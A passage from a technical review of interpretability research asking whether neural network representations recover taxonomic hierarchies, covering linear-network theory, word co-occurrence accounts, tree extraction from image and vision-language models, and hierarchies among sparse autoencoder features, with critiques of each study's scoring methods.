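| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition writes such a table $O$ as a sum of simple patterns,

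$$O=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^{\mathsf T},$$

where $v^\alpha$ is a pattern over the items, $u^\alpha$ is the matching pattern over the properties, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the pair. The item patterns are the eigenvectors of $O^{\mathsf T}O$, which counts the properties that two items have in common. Here that count is 3 for an item with itself, 2 for canary and salmon or for oak and rose, and 1 for an animal and a plant. The result is:

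| Pattern over canary, salmon, oak, rose | What it separates | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1,1)/2$ | Nothing | $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ |
| $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$ | Animals from plants | $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ |
| $(1,-1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ | Canary from salmon | 1 |
| $(0,0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | Oak from rose | 1 |

Apart from the uniform pattern, each of these corresponds to a split in the tree, and the broadest split has the largest singular value. Saxe and colleagues prove that this also holds for larger trees under a model that resembles evolution. In this model, each property starts at the root with a random value of $+1$ or $-1$ and has a small chance of flipping on each branch, so items with a recent common ancestor agree on more properties.

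The network learns the patterns separately. If $a_\alpha$ is the strength with which it has learned pattern $\alpha$ so far, then

$$\tau\frac{da_\alpha}{dt}=2a_\alpha(s_\alpha-a_\alpha),$$

where the constant $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. Progress is slow at first because each layer learns in proportion to what the other already transmits. Starting from a small strength $\epsilon$, the network needs a time of about

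$$t_\alpha\approx\frac{\tau}{s_\alpha}\ln\frac{s_\alpha}{\epsilon}$$

to learn the pattern. With the singular values above and $\epsilon=0.001$, the uniform pattern takes about $3.0\tau$, the split between animals and plants $4.3\tau$, and the two finer splits $6.9\tau$. A network with a single layer of weights lacks the factor $1/s_\alpha$ and learns all the patterns at about the same time, between $6.9\tau$ and $7.9\tau$.

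The hidden vector of item $i$ has coordinates $\sqrt{a_\alpha}\,v_i^\alpha$. When the network has learned to separate animals from plants but not yet canary from salmon, the vectors for canary and salmon coincide. At the end of training, the squared distance between canary and salmon is 2.0, and the squared distance between an animal and a plant is 2.73. A dendrogram of the hidden vectors therefore joins canary to salmon and oak to rose before it joins animals to plants.

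The same calculation for the shared properties of the eight invented entities gives singular values of 5.3 for the uniform pattern, 3.5 for the top split, 2 for each of the two splits below it, and 0 for the splits between partners. The test properties add a weak difference between partners, but on this theory the pairs should still be the easiest part of the tree to recover.

### Transfer in the linear network

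The theory also predicts how the network extends a new property. Suppose it learns that canaries have some new property by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. Its prediction for item $j$, after learning the property for item $i$, is

$$\hat y_j=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}.$$

For the four items, this gives salmon a value of 0.37 and oak 0.14. Earlier in training, when canary and salmon still coincide, salmon gets 1 and oak 0.21. Transfer therefore becomes narrower as the network learns finer distinctions. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children, who generalise more narrowly as they grow older. The same vectors determine both the dendrogram and the transfer, so the theory gives a reason to expect the two main results of Sobotka and colleagues to occur together.

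But a network can predict every property in the table correctly and have a different geometry. If we stretch the hidden direction that separates canary from salmon by a factor of three and shrink the weights that read it by the same factor, all predictions stay the same. The squared distance between canary and salmon, however, rises to 18, while that between canary and oak is only 6.7, so a dendrogram would no longer join the two animals first. The stretched network would also extend new properties differently, although it predicts the seven known ones correctly. Saxe and colleagues show that networks trained on the same table are guaranteed to have the same similarities only if they solve the task with the smallest possible weights. Networks that start from small random weights come close to doing so.

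The theory assumes a linear network that starts with almost no knowledge, and according to its supplement, learning can look very different in a network that already has a lot of it. Pythia and OLMo 2 are nonlinear and had been trained on billions of words before they were given the invented entities. Sobotka and colleagues describe their result as validating the theory, which is a little strong. The final tree fits the theory, but it would also fit any learning procedure that places items with shared properties close together. A more specific test would be whether the models separated the two groups of four before they separated the four pairs.

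Even the linear network doesn't always learn broad splits first. If the members of different narrow categories have opposite properties, the narrow splits can have larger singular values, and the network will then learn them sooner. The equations also don't favour trees. When the items form a ring or a grid, the hidden vectors take on that arrangement, although hierarchical clustering would still return a dendrogram.

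### Trees from word co-occurrence

A language model doesn't receive a table of properties, so something in the text has to take its place. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Nava and Wyart, argues that it is how often words appear near one another. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together within a window of text, and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$ by itself. Their measure of co-occurrence is

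$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

which is 0 when two words appear together exactly as often as chance would produce, and at most 2. Earlier research on word2vec, a method from 2013 for learning word vectors, showed that its vectors approximately reproduce this matrix, so the dot product of the vectors for $i$ and $j$ is close to $M_{ij}$.

The main assumption is that $M_{ij}$ is positive, depends only on the number of links $d$ between the two words in WordNet's hierarchy, and falls as $d$ increases. This holds well on average. In English Wikipedia, the mean of $M_{ij}$ follows $f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, so each additional link reduces it by about 71%. Individual word pairs deviate from the mean, and the theory treats these deviations as noise.

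Consider a tree in which organism divides into animal and plant, animal into bird and fish, and plant into tree and flower. All seven words have vectors, including the names of the categories. Nava and Wyart derive the main directions of variation among these vectors as follows:

1. Distances stay the same if bird and fish change places, or if animal and plant do together with everything below them. Since $M$ depends only on distance, these swaps leave it unchanged too.
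2. Because of this symmetry, the eigenvectors of $M$ can take two forms. Some have one value for all words at the same level. The others belong to a single split, with opposite signs on its two sides and zeros everywhere else. A word outside the split is equally far from both sides, so their contributions to it cancel.
3. Because every entry of $M$ is positive, the strongest eigenvector has the same sign for all words and separates none of the branches.
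4. The matrix that describes a lower split is a corner of the matrix that describes a higher one, so its largest eigenvalue cannot be larger. Broad splits therefore come before fine ones or tie with them.

With the function fitted to Wikipedia, the largest eigenvalues for this tree are 3.47 for the pattern without a split, 2.71 for the split between animals and plants, and 1.80 for each of the two lower splits. The theory of Saxe and colleagues gives the same order for when a network learns these directions, whereas here the order describes their strength in the finished vectors.

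The proof requires a regular tree, in which all nodes at the same level have equally many children. Nava and Wyart therefore tested it on binary trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word. They compared the $k$ strongest predicted directions, the columns of $V_k$, with the $k$ strongest actual ones, $U_k$:

$$g(k)=\frac1k\lVert U_k^{\mathsf T}V_k\rVert_F^2.$$

This is 1 when the two sets of directions span the same space and $k/15$ on average for random directions.

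The word2vec-style vectors come directly from the eigenvectors of $M$, and the predicted function was also fitted to $M$, so a match mainly shows that the average pattern carries over to individual trees. The vectors from Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model than Gemma 2, are a more independent test. They are the model's unembeddings, one vector per token, which it uses to score candidates for the next token. Both kinds of vectors matched the theory much better than vectors assigned to the wrong words, and better than a stricter control that shuffled the words only within each tree.

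Trees under the same root share many of their words, so the test is smaller than the number of trees suggests. Only 21 root words had enough descendants for trees of this size. A repeat with seven-word trees covered 144 roots, and most again did better than the stricter control.

The match was much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, though still above the controls. Each prompt was a single capitalised word, so better prompts might improve the match. So far, the evidence for the co-occurrence account is good for the vectors at a model's output but only modest for the activations that taxonomy recovery usually clusters.

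If dot products equal $f(d)$, as the theory predicts, the squared distance between two words is $2[f(0)-f(d)]$. Among the eight words at the bottom of a 15-word tree, this is 3.60 for words with the same parent, 3.91 for words that share only a grandparent, and 3.93 for words on opposite sides of the root. Without noise, any standard linkage would recover the tree, but the last two distances differ by less than 1%, so small departures from the average could easily scramble the upper joins of the dendrogram. However, clustering of real activations often gets the broad division right and makes its mistakes lower down, as it did for the 26 animals in Gemma 2 2B. The fitted function therefore probably leaves out something that keeps broad categories apart, such as the different topics of the texts in which animals and plants appear.

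### A tree without a mechanism for hierarchy

If co-occurrence is enough to produce a tree, then recovering one doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for hierarchy. The same applies to a pattern that Park and colleagues found, in which the direction from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from animal to bird, is nearly perpendicular to the vector for the general concept. They explained the pattern as useful because it would let a model change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart found approximately the same pattern in vectors computed from the function $f$ alone, without a language model.

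They conclude that this organisation may be useful but "is not driven by" its usefulness. Their results support a weaker claim, that text statistics are enough to produce the pattern approximately. A language model could start with a geometry that comes from these statistics and strengthen it wherever that improves its predictions. In the linear network, too, the tree comes entirely from the statistics of the training data, yet it determines how new properties spread.

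The invented taxonomy shows that words don't have to appear near each other to end up in the same branch. Sobotka and colleagues put all eight entities into the same sequences and shuffled the sentences, so partners' names appeared together about as often as any other two names. Partners shared the properties stated about them. Direct co-occurrence between the names therefore can't explain the recovered tree, but it can still be explained statistically if names become similar by occurring with the same words.

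*Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* (2018) provides evidence that this kind of learning also works on untidy text. A simple recurrent network, a more elaborate recurrent network and a version of word2vec all learned semantic relationships among 720 test words after training on over 5 million words of speech addressed to children. Since the three models work quite differently, the structure probably comes more from the text than from any one model's design.

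A stronger test for natural taxonomies would use words for which co-occurrence and taxonomy disagree. "Dog" probably appears near "cat" more often than near "wolf", so direct co-occurrence predicts that dog pairs with cat in the earlier example with eight nouns. If a model's activations follow the taxonomy in many such cases, for example by pairing dog with wolf, the model has learned more than which words appear near each other. Comparing dogs with oaks can't show this, because co-occurrence and taxonomy predict the same result.

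## Results with natural taxonomies

Researchers don't control what text and pictures of dogs a model was trained on, so a match with a natural taxonomy is harder to explain than a match with an invented one, and often harder to measure. Studies generally find that related items cluster together, but each study uses its own score, and some scores stay high even when the tree has serious mistakes.

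### Image classifiers and WordNet

In 2023, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, compared trees from image classifiers with WordNet. The standard classifiers had learned to tell apart the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 or the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, without any information about broader categories. The researchers built and scored each tree as follows:

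1. Run test images through the network and calculate the rank correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons.
2. Link two neurons if their correlation is above 0.3. Every class has its own output neuron, so the classes are part of this graph.
3. Turn the graph into vectors with a standard method (Node2Vec or FastRP), so that neurons with similar connections get similar vectors.
4. Cluster the vectors agglomeratively.
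5. Calculate the F1 between each cluster and each WordNet category, pair clusters with categories using the Hungarian algorithm, and remove the clusters left over.
6. Compare the links in the resulting tree with those in WordNet.

The direct score is an F1 for links between a category and its immediate parent. The transitive score also includes links to more distant ancestors, so placing German shepherds under dogs counts as correct even if WordNet's intermediate category of shepherd dogs is missing.

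Removing the leftover clusters solves the problem of extra splits in a binary dendrogram, but matching clusters to categories can also hide missing categories. In the eight-noun example, one recovered tree groups dog with cat and wolf with lion. The Hungarian algorithm must assign a cluster to "canine", and the best available is either dog and cat or wolf and lion. Half of the links below it then count as correct. The tree gets a direct score of 0.86 and a transitive score of 0.94, although it has no group for canines or felines. The crossed tree, which joins canines to trees, also has a direct score of 0.86, but its transitive score is 0.82 because its mistakes are nearer the root.

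These are the best scores with Node2Vec:

| Network | CIFAR-100, direct | CIFAR-100, transitive | ImageNet, direct | ImageNet, transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-100) or ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The same ResNet, also trained on a class hierarchy | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

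Training clearly made the trees more like WordNet. An untrained network still gets a direct score of 0.22 on ImageNet, probably because the pairing uses the labels and because categories with only two or three classes are easy to match in any tree. The comparison is cleanest for VGG-16, which can be compared with an untrained version of itself. An untrained ResNet could score differently, since it passes the input to later layers more directly.

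Each figure is the best result from several combinations of linkage and distance, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The researchers also ran significance tests between networks, but they treated the combinations as if they were repeated experiments. The tests therefore show that a difference holds across clustering methods, but not whether it would hold if the networks were retrained.

The last row is a positive control. These networks had extra branches trained to predict the broader categories, so their scores don't count as unsupervised recovery, but they show roughly what the method returns when a network has certainly learned a hierarchy. Their transitive score on ImageNet is only 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary ResNet. Either ordinary training already produces most of the hierarchy, or the extraction method loses much of what the network represents, so a score of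 0.40 is weak evidence that a hierarchy is missing.

### Vision-language models and human ontologies

A vision-language model has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) extracted trees from 13 such models, including nine versions of OpenAI's CLIP. They used the classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset.

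Each class had a single vector, averaged from its training images, its text descriptions or both. Average linkage on cosine distance then produced the tree. Combining 13 models, four collections and three kinds of class vector gave 156 experiments.

The researchers gave each internal node the average of its children's vectors and named it after the closest WordNet term, using each term only once. The names can make odd groups easy to notice. For example, in the tree from one model's image vectors for CIFAR-10, bird and deer share a parent named "avifaunal", an adjective for bird life.

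The main score compares the tree with three ontologies, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago, which are large formal catalogues of concepts and their relationships. Every internal node of the tree stands for the lowest common ancestor, in the ontology, of all the classes below it. If the ontology has $\delta$ steps down from a node's category to its child's, the link between them scores

$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{1}{0.5\,\delta}\right),$$

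or 0 if there is no path. Hierarchical consistency is the average over all links. A link that skips one level still scores 1, and a link that skips two scores 0.67.

Under this definition, the score hardly drops when the grouping is wrong. The classes below a child are also below its parent, so in a reference without multiple parents, a path always runs from the parent's category down to the child's. A link loses points only if it jumps three or more levels. For the eight nouns, the recovered tree and the crossed tree both score a perfect 1. A balanced tree with the nouns in random positions scores 0.89 on average, and the worst possible balanced tree, which pairs each animal with a plant, scores 0.81.

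These values depend on the assumption that a link scores 1 when parent and child stand for the same category, where the formula divides by zero. The results for birds imply that such links do score 1. With image and text vectors combined, the trees for CUB have a consistency of 1.0 with OpenCyc. A binary tree of 200 species has 199 internal nodes, and OpenCyc can't plausibly have a separate category for each, so many links must connect two nodes with the same category. If those links scored 0, the average could not be 1.0.

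Scores also depend heavily on the ontology. For the same CIFAR-10 trees, again with image and text combined, the average consistency was 0.71 with Yago, 0.82 with SUMO and 0.88 with OpenCyc. To interpret any of these figures, a reader would need the score of shuffled trees over the same classes and ontology.

Schwalbe and colleagues do give a random baseline for a different measure, the normalised edit distance between two trees. Two random binary trees with 1,000 leaves have a distance of about 0.54. The average distance between the tree from a model's image encoder and the tree from its text encoder ranged from 0.56 to 0.65. By this measure, training the two encoders to agree on individual pictures and captions did not make them arrange the classes alike. The comparison with random trees is approximate, because the baseline is for 1,000 leaves only and the averages include trees with 10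 and 100.

The trees were also very unbalanced. For ImageNet, the longest path from root to leaf had 51 steps on average, compared with 10 for a balanced tree of 1,000 classes. Average linkage often adds classes to a large group one at a time, which creates many internal nodes with no counterpart in any ontology.

### The trade-off between accuracy and plausibility

Across 156 experiments, consistency with the ontologies tended to fall as classification accuracy rose. The correlations were −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for Yago and −0.22 for OpenCyc, all statistically significant. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between telling classes apart and arranging them as people would.

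The experiments mix four collections of images, however, and the collections differ a great deal on both measures. Averaged over models and kinds of class vector, the figures are:

| Collection | Classes | Accuracy | Consistency with Yago |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.6% | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 67.5% | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 0.74 |
| CUB | 200 | 49% | 0.87 |

Consistency is lowest for the easiest collection and highest for the hardest. The easiest has ten very different classes, so links between them often have to jump several levels of an ontology. The hardest has two hundred classes of birds, which sit so close together in the ontology that almost any tree of them will be consistent with it. These differences between collections would produce a negative correlation between accuracy and plausibility even if the two were unrelated within each collection.

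Comparing models avoids most of this problem, because every model was tested on the same collections. Across the 13 models, average accuracy correlates with consistency at about 0.5 for Yago, 0.4 for SUMO and 0 for OpenCyc. The positive correlations don't mean much, because there are too few models and they differ too little in consistency. But the correlations give no sign that more accurate models have less plausible trees. The larger SigLIP model had the highest accuracy and the highest consistency with both Yago and SUMO.

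Comparing image and text vectors gives the trade-off a little more support. On average, text vectors were slightly more consistent, by 0.015, while image vectors were 22 percentage points more accurate. Most of the accuracy gap comes from the birds, where text vectors reached 4.4% and image vectors 75.4%. On the other three collections, the gap averages about 7 points. Some gap is expected because the image vectors are averages of labelled training pictures and the test items are also pictures.

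Text's small advantage in consistency may also come from the descriptions. Outside the bird collection, these consisted of WordNet's terms, synonyms and definitions. A dictionary definition usually names a broader category, as in "a bird that...", so the text encoder may have received part of the taxonomy as input. A comparison using only the class names would show how much the definitions contributed.

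### Sorting images with the extracted tree

The same study tests whether the tree describes how the model classifies. Ordinary classification assigns a picture to the class with the closest vector. The alternative method starts at the root and moves at each node to the child whose vector is closer to the picture's, until it reaches a class. If the tree captures the arrangement of the classes well, the two methods should usually agree.

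Accuracy with the tree was 94% of ordinary accuracy for CIFAR-10, 55% for CIFAR-100, 37% for the birds and 26% for ImageNet. Even where the figure is low, the tree may group the classes sensibly and still be a poor way to classify individual pictures. A broad group such as "animal" can be wide and irregular, so an unusual animal may be closer to the average of some group of objects than to the average of the animals.

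Errors also occurred above the lowest levels. On ImageNet, pictures followed 39% of the correct path on average, and 18% reached the correct class. The rest must therefore have followed only about a quarter of their path, on average, before the first error.

Schwalbe and colleagues also let the procedure stop at an internal node when neither child was similar enough. If the internal nodes stood for the right broader categories, stopping early should bring the answers closer to the correct class. It did so for the larger collections when distance was measured in the extracted tree, but not when it was measured in SUMO, where early stopping raised the average distance on ImageNet from 4.0 steps to 4.4. This result is better evidence about the internal nodes than the consistency score, and it suggests that many of them do not correspond to human categories.

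### Twenty-six animals in Gemma 2

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* represents each of 26 animals by a set of SAE features instead of a vector. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B for each animal's taxonomic class, order or family. At every layer they kept the five strongest features at each token, and they linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together over the prompt. They discarded features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. The remaining features formed connected components, and the researchers looked for those whose removal changed the model's answer.

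The paper builds the tree using each animal's component from the question about its family. It defines the distance between two animals as 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of their components, then applies agglomerative clustering. The resulting tree was better for classes than for orders and families, but the paper gives no score for it and no comparison with a control.

A spelling baseline would be especially helpful here because one of the animals is the angelfish, whose name contains "fish". In the paper's main experiments, most components for countries and all components for words start in the first layer, where features depend mainly on the word itself. If the same is true for animals, two names that share a token may share features for that reason alone. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) also reports that clusters in the lower layers of code models match prefixes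 and suffixes most strongly.

The components were also nested in another way. An animal's component for the question about class was generally part of its component for order, which in turn was part of its component for family. This means that narrower questions involve more features. Because all three components belong to the same animal, the nesting doesn't show that dogs and wolves share features that cats lack, which is what the tree is used to test.

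### Features can overlap

A match means something different when the groups are features instead of clusters, because features can partly overlap. Clusters in a flat partition can't share items, and groups in a dendrogram can nest but not partly overlap, so a tree of the eight nouns can group dog with the canines or with the domestic animals, but not both.

An SAE can have one feature that responds to canines and another that responds to domestic animals, and "dog" can activate both. A researcher can then find both categories without having to choose one as the parent of "dog". This is an advantage for natural taxonomies, where items usually belong to several sensible categories.

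Features allow many more candidate matches than a dendrogram does. A dendrogram of eight nouns has 15 nodes, counting the single nouns, while features could in principle pick out any of the 255 non-empty sets of nouns. If a feature's activations rank the eight nouns in random order and the researcher may choose any threshold, the feature matches "canine" perfectly when dog and wolf take the top two places, which has a probability of 1 in 28. With 100 such features, the probability that at least one matches perfectly is 97%. In a random balanced tree, the probability that dog is paired with wolf is only 1 in 7.

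Good matches also don't guarantee nesting. In a dendrogram, everything in the canine branch is also in the branch above it. For features, the researcher has to check that the broader feature is active whenever the narrower one is. Often it isn't, because of feature absorption. An SAE learns to use few active features at a time, and it can use one fewer by letting the "dog" feature also carry the information that a dog is an animal. The "animal" feature then doesn't activate for dogs. If it still activates for wolf, cat and lion, its F1 for "animal" among the eight nouns is 0.86, even though the "dog" feature is no longer nested under it.

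### Hierarchies among SAE features

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for nesting directly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They trained six types of SAE on image activations from CLIP, DINOv2 (a model trained on images alone) and the language model Gemma-4 E2B. Each SAE had about 6,144 features, with 64 normally active at a time.

They then drew a graph of the features. If $a_c(x)$ is the activation of feature $c$ on image $x$, feature $p$ becomes a parent of $c$ when

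$$\frac{\sum_{x:\,p\ \text{active}} a_c(x)}{\sum_x a_c(x)}\ge 0.9,$$

meaning that at least 90% of the child's total activation occurs on images where the parent is active as well. The researchers left out rare features, very small groups and features with an implausible number of children. They also removed links that merely repeat a longer path.

Chance is unlikely to produce many of these links. The average feature is active on about 1% of images, so an unrelated feature would fall far below 90%. But the child in a link isn't always a kind of the parent. In one example, a feature for birds has children for various birds and for angels, presumably because of their wings. In another, a feature for chickens has children for roosters, hens and eggs. A feature for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which look different but share an English word. Several of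 these links would be errors if scored against WordNet, but Grandien and colleagues deliberately allow looser relationships, such as a racket being an aspect of tennis.

Most of the hierarchies were shallow. The standard SAE on CLIP gave a graph with 2,120 features, about a third of the total, and only 80 of these were at the third level or below. The exception was a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct each activation several times, with 64 active features, then 128, and so on up to all of them. Its graph had 3,341 features, 1,147 of them at the third level or below. It also had 6,170 links, while a tree of this size could have only 3,340, which means that many features had more than one parent. Even here, specificity differed clearly only between the first and second levels, and deeper levels were about equally specific.

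One type of SAE has a hierarchy built into its design, with 361 parent features and 16 children for each. The children nearly always appeared with their parents, as the design requires, but by the study's measure almost none were more specific than their parents, compared with the half expected by chance. A network can thus have a well-formed hierarchy of features that doesn't correspond to general and specific concepts.

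The study also describes a softer form of absorption. Even when parent and child features were both active, the parent was often weaker when the child was stronger. This occurred to some degree in every type of SAE and looked similar across all three models, so the cause is probably the way SAEs are trained rather than the activations. A missing hierarchy among SAE features is therefore poor evidence that the activations lack one.

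The researchers judge a feature's specificity by the similarity of the images that activate it, and they use the ImageNet hierarchy only to check their structural measures. None of these results measures agreement with a taxonomy, so they support claims about nesting among features, but not yet about the recovery of WordNet or biological classes.

### Dictionary size and the species hierarchy

The number of features may decide which levels of a taxonomy an SAE can recover. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that a representation is a sum of a few features out of a very large fixed set:

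$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its strength for text $x$. At most $K$ of the $M$ features have nonzero strength for any given text. They prove that, under further conditions, an SAE with fewer than $M$ features recovers the most common features first if it allows a suitable number of active features. Larger SAEs keep these and add rarer ones.

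Researchers had often seen a broad feature in a small SAE "split" into narrower ones in a larger SAE, with the broad one disappearing. The theory predicts that the broad feature will return once the SAE is large enough to hold both it and the narrower ones.

Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on the outputs of two models that turn whole texts into vectors. They counted a feature as recovering a concept if, for some threshold, activity above that threshold matched the presence of the concept with a high enough F1 score. The hierarchies they tested were prefixes, places and biological species. In all three, recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest sizes, about 65,000 and 131,000 features. In some cases, recovery of a parent concept fell at first as the SAEs got larger and then rose again, as predicted.

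Some of the rise could come from searching more features. An SAE with 131,072 features has 256 times as many candidates as one with 512, and taking the best F1 from a larger set gives a higher score even if the features are random. Suppose a species is mentioned in 3 of 1,000 texts, and each random feature is active on 3 texts. The probability that at least one feature is active on two or more of the species' texts, for an F1 of at least 0.67, is 1% with 512 features and 91% with 131,072. Scoring the chosen feature on held-out texts would remove this advantage.

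The objection is less serious for broad categories, which are hard to match by accident because they cover many texts. The objection also can't explain why recovery of parents fell at first, since a larger search should raise scores throughout. About 70% of the features recovered by SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger SAEs, which suggests that many features are stable. The pattern therefore seems real, although the size of the improvement for individual species is uncertain.

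Researchers trying to recover a taxonomy should test SAEs of several sizes. Someone who tries only a medium-sized SAE might find narrow categories without their parents and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the upper levels.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Items | Model | Groups | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta and colleagues | 100 or 1,000 image classes | ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, correlations between neurons | Agglomerative tree, several linkages | Direct F1 of 0.50 in both; transitive 0.38 and 0.40 | Untrained VGG-16: direct 0.24 and 0.22; transitive 0.13 and 0.03 |
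| Schwalbe and colleagues | 10 to 1,000 image classes | 13 vision-language models, output vectors | Average linkage | Consistency with Yago between 0.71 and 0.87 | Random trees, for edit distance |
| *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* | 26 animals | Gemma 2 2B, SAE features from many layers | Agglomerative tree on Jaccard distance | Very accurate for class, mistakes for order and family | None |
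| Grandien and colleagues | Up to 6,144 features | CLIP, DINOv2, and layer 26 of Gemma-4 E2B | Graph of features active together | Mostly two levels | Random values for several measures |
| Peng and colleagues | Texts, including ones about species | Two text-embedding models, output vectors | Best single feature | Every level recovered best with about 65,000 or 131,000 features | Smaller SAEs |

The results in this table can't be ranked because they use different measures. The 0.40 for ImageNet in the first row is better evidence of recovery than the 0.79 for ImageNet used in the second row, since an untrained network scores 0.03 on the first measure, while almost any tree scores high on the second. The benchmark of 20 languages in Gemma 2 doesn't fit in the table because its labels are flat.

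The studies also differ in how much of the taxonomy the researchers supplied. The hierarchy-trained ResNets learned the broader categories from labels, so they can serve as a control but not as an example of recovery. The same applies to a second experiment by Schwalbe and colleagues, who trained a small network to move a model's vectors towards a chosen tree. When the target was the original CIFAR-10 tree with two classes swapped, training left the distance to it at 59% to 85% of its starting value, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy with text vectors by 17 to 21 percentage points.

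SAEs with a built-in hierarchy have levels by design, so the presence of levels is not informative. A match with WordNet still would be, because these SAEs are trained without the taxonomy. In both studies of image classes, only the grouping above the classes is unsupervised.

Both theories of how trees form predict that broad distinctions are stronger, so results should be better at broad levels than at fine ones. The results for the 26 animals fit this expectation, although so few animals can't fill many orders and families, and one misplaced animal may be enough to break a family. Classifiers show the same pattern partly because a picture with the right narrow label also has the right broad one. A tree can have the right narrow groups and the wrong broad ones, as the crossed tree shows, so a good top split is informative.

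The other studies give the expectation little support. In the ImageNet trees from ResNet-152, the direct score is higher than the transitive one, which includes more of the broad relationships. But the untrained network's direct score is also much higher than its transitive score. When both scores are rescaled so that the untrained network is at 0 and a perfect match is at 1, they are nearly equal, at 0.36 for direct links and 0.38 for transitive ones. In the vision-language models, images often followed a wrong branch early, although that test depends on group averages as well as on the tree. Among SAE features, the clearest difference in specificity was between the top two levels, but those levels come from the features themselves and not from a taxonomy.

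A direct comparison would require the same items, a score for each level, and labels shuffled within the level above. The 1,000 ImageNet classes would be suitable, because WordNet supplies many levels and there are enough classes to test most levels separately. Schwalbe and colleagues' trees could be rescored this way without rerunning the models.

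## What a recovered tree does and does not show about a model

Even a perfect match that beats every control doesn't establish which relation the tree reflects. The tree is built from distances, which are the same in both directions, while "is a kind of" is not symmetric, since every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. In most studies, the leaves are items and a researcher names the internal groups, so the dendrogram itself doesn't contain the word "animal".

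Relations other than "is a kind of" can produce the same tree. Osaka is part of Japan and Japan is part of Asia, so a dendrogram of cities could match the continents perfectly, although no city is a kind of continent. Shared topics can also produce a tree that looks like a taxonomy. A tree that separates violin and cello from hammer and wrench matches the categories of instruments and tools, but it would also result if the model recorded only that some words come from texts about concerts and others from texts about repairs. Adding "conductor" and "plumber" would distinguish the two explanations. The two words would cluster together if the tree reflected kind, but if it reflected topic, "conductor" would join the instruments and "plumber" the tools.

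The way a model extends new facts can test whether it represents the direction of "is a kind of". A fact about all birds applies to owls, but the reverse needn't hold, so a model that represents this relation should extend new facts from a category to its subcategories more readily than the reverse. Sobotka and colleagues measured property transfer between partners at the same level, so similarity alone could explain it.

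### Hierarchy in a small part of the space

A poor match can also occur when the activations do carry the taxonomy, because distances add up every difference between two vectors. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. Suppose that 160 of them carry the taxonomy, that dog and wolf agree on all 160, and that everything else about dog, wolf and oak is independent random variation. Measured on the 160 numbers alone, dog is always closer to wolf than to oak. Measured on all 4,096, dog is closer to wolf about 93% of the time if every number has the same standard deviation, and 64% of the time if the numbers outside the 160 have twice the standard deviation. A correct dendrogram requires many such comparisons to be right.

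Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used labels to look for a subspace of this kind. They studied two Llama models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their hierarchies covered places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. The method has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to name an item's parent category, such as Japan for Osaka. Record the activation $s$ at the item's last token in a middle layer, and the activation $o$ for the parent's name in a later layer.
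2. Approximate the model's computation between the two layers by a linear map, $o\approx Ws+b$. The matrix $W$ describes how small changes in $s$ change $o$, averaged over eight examples.
3. Run the map backwards from the parent, using only the strongest directions of $W$. Averaging $W^{\dagger}(o-b)$ over examples with the same parent $c$, where $W^{\dagger}$ is the restricted inverse, and scaling the result to unit length gives a category vector $v_c$.
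4. Assign a new item with activation $a$ to the category with the largest $v_c\cdot a$.

The researchers trained a separate map for each level of each domain's hierarchy and tested it on branches not used in training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa, so the map could not have memorised that Osaka is in Japan. The vector for an unseen category comes from the model's activations for the category's name. It is unclear from the paper whether the tested items also contributed to those activations; if they did, that could raise the scores somewhat.

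They also tested whether the category vectors affect the model's answers. To move an item from parent $c$ to parent $c'$, they changed its activation at every layer:

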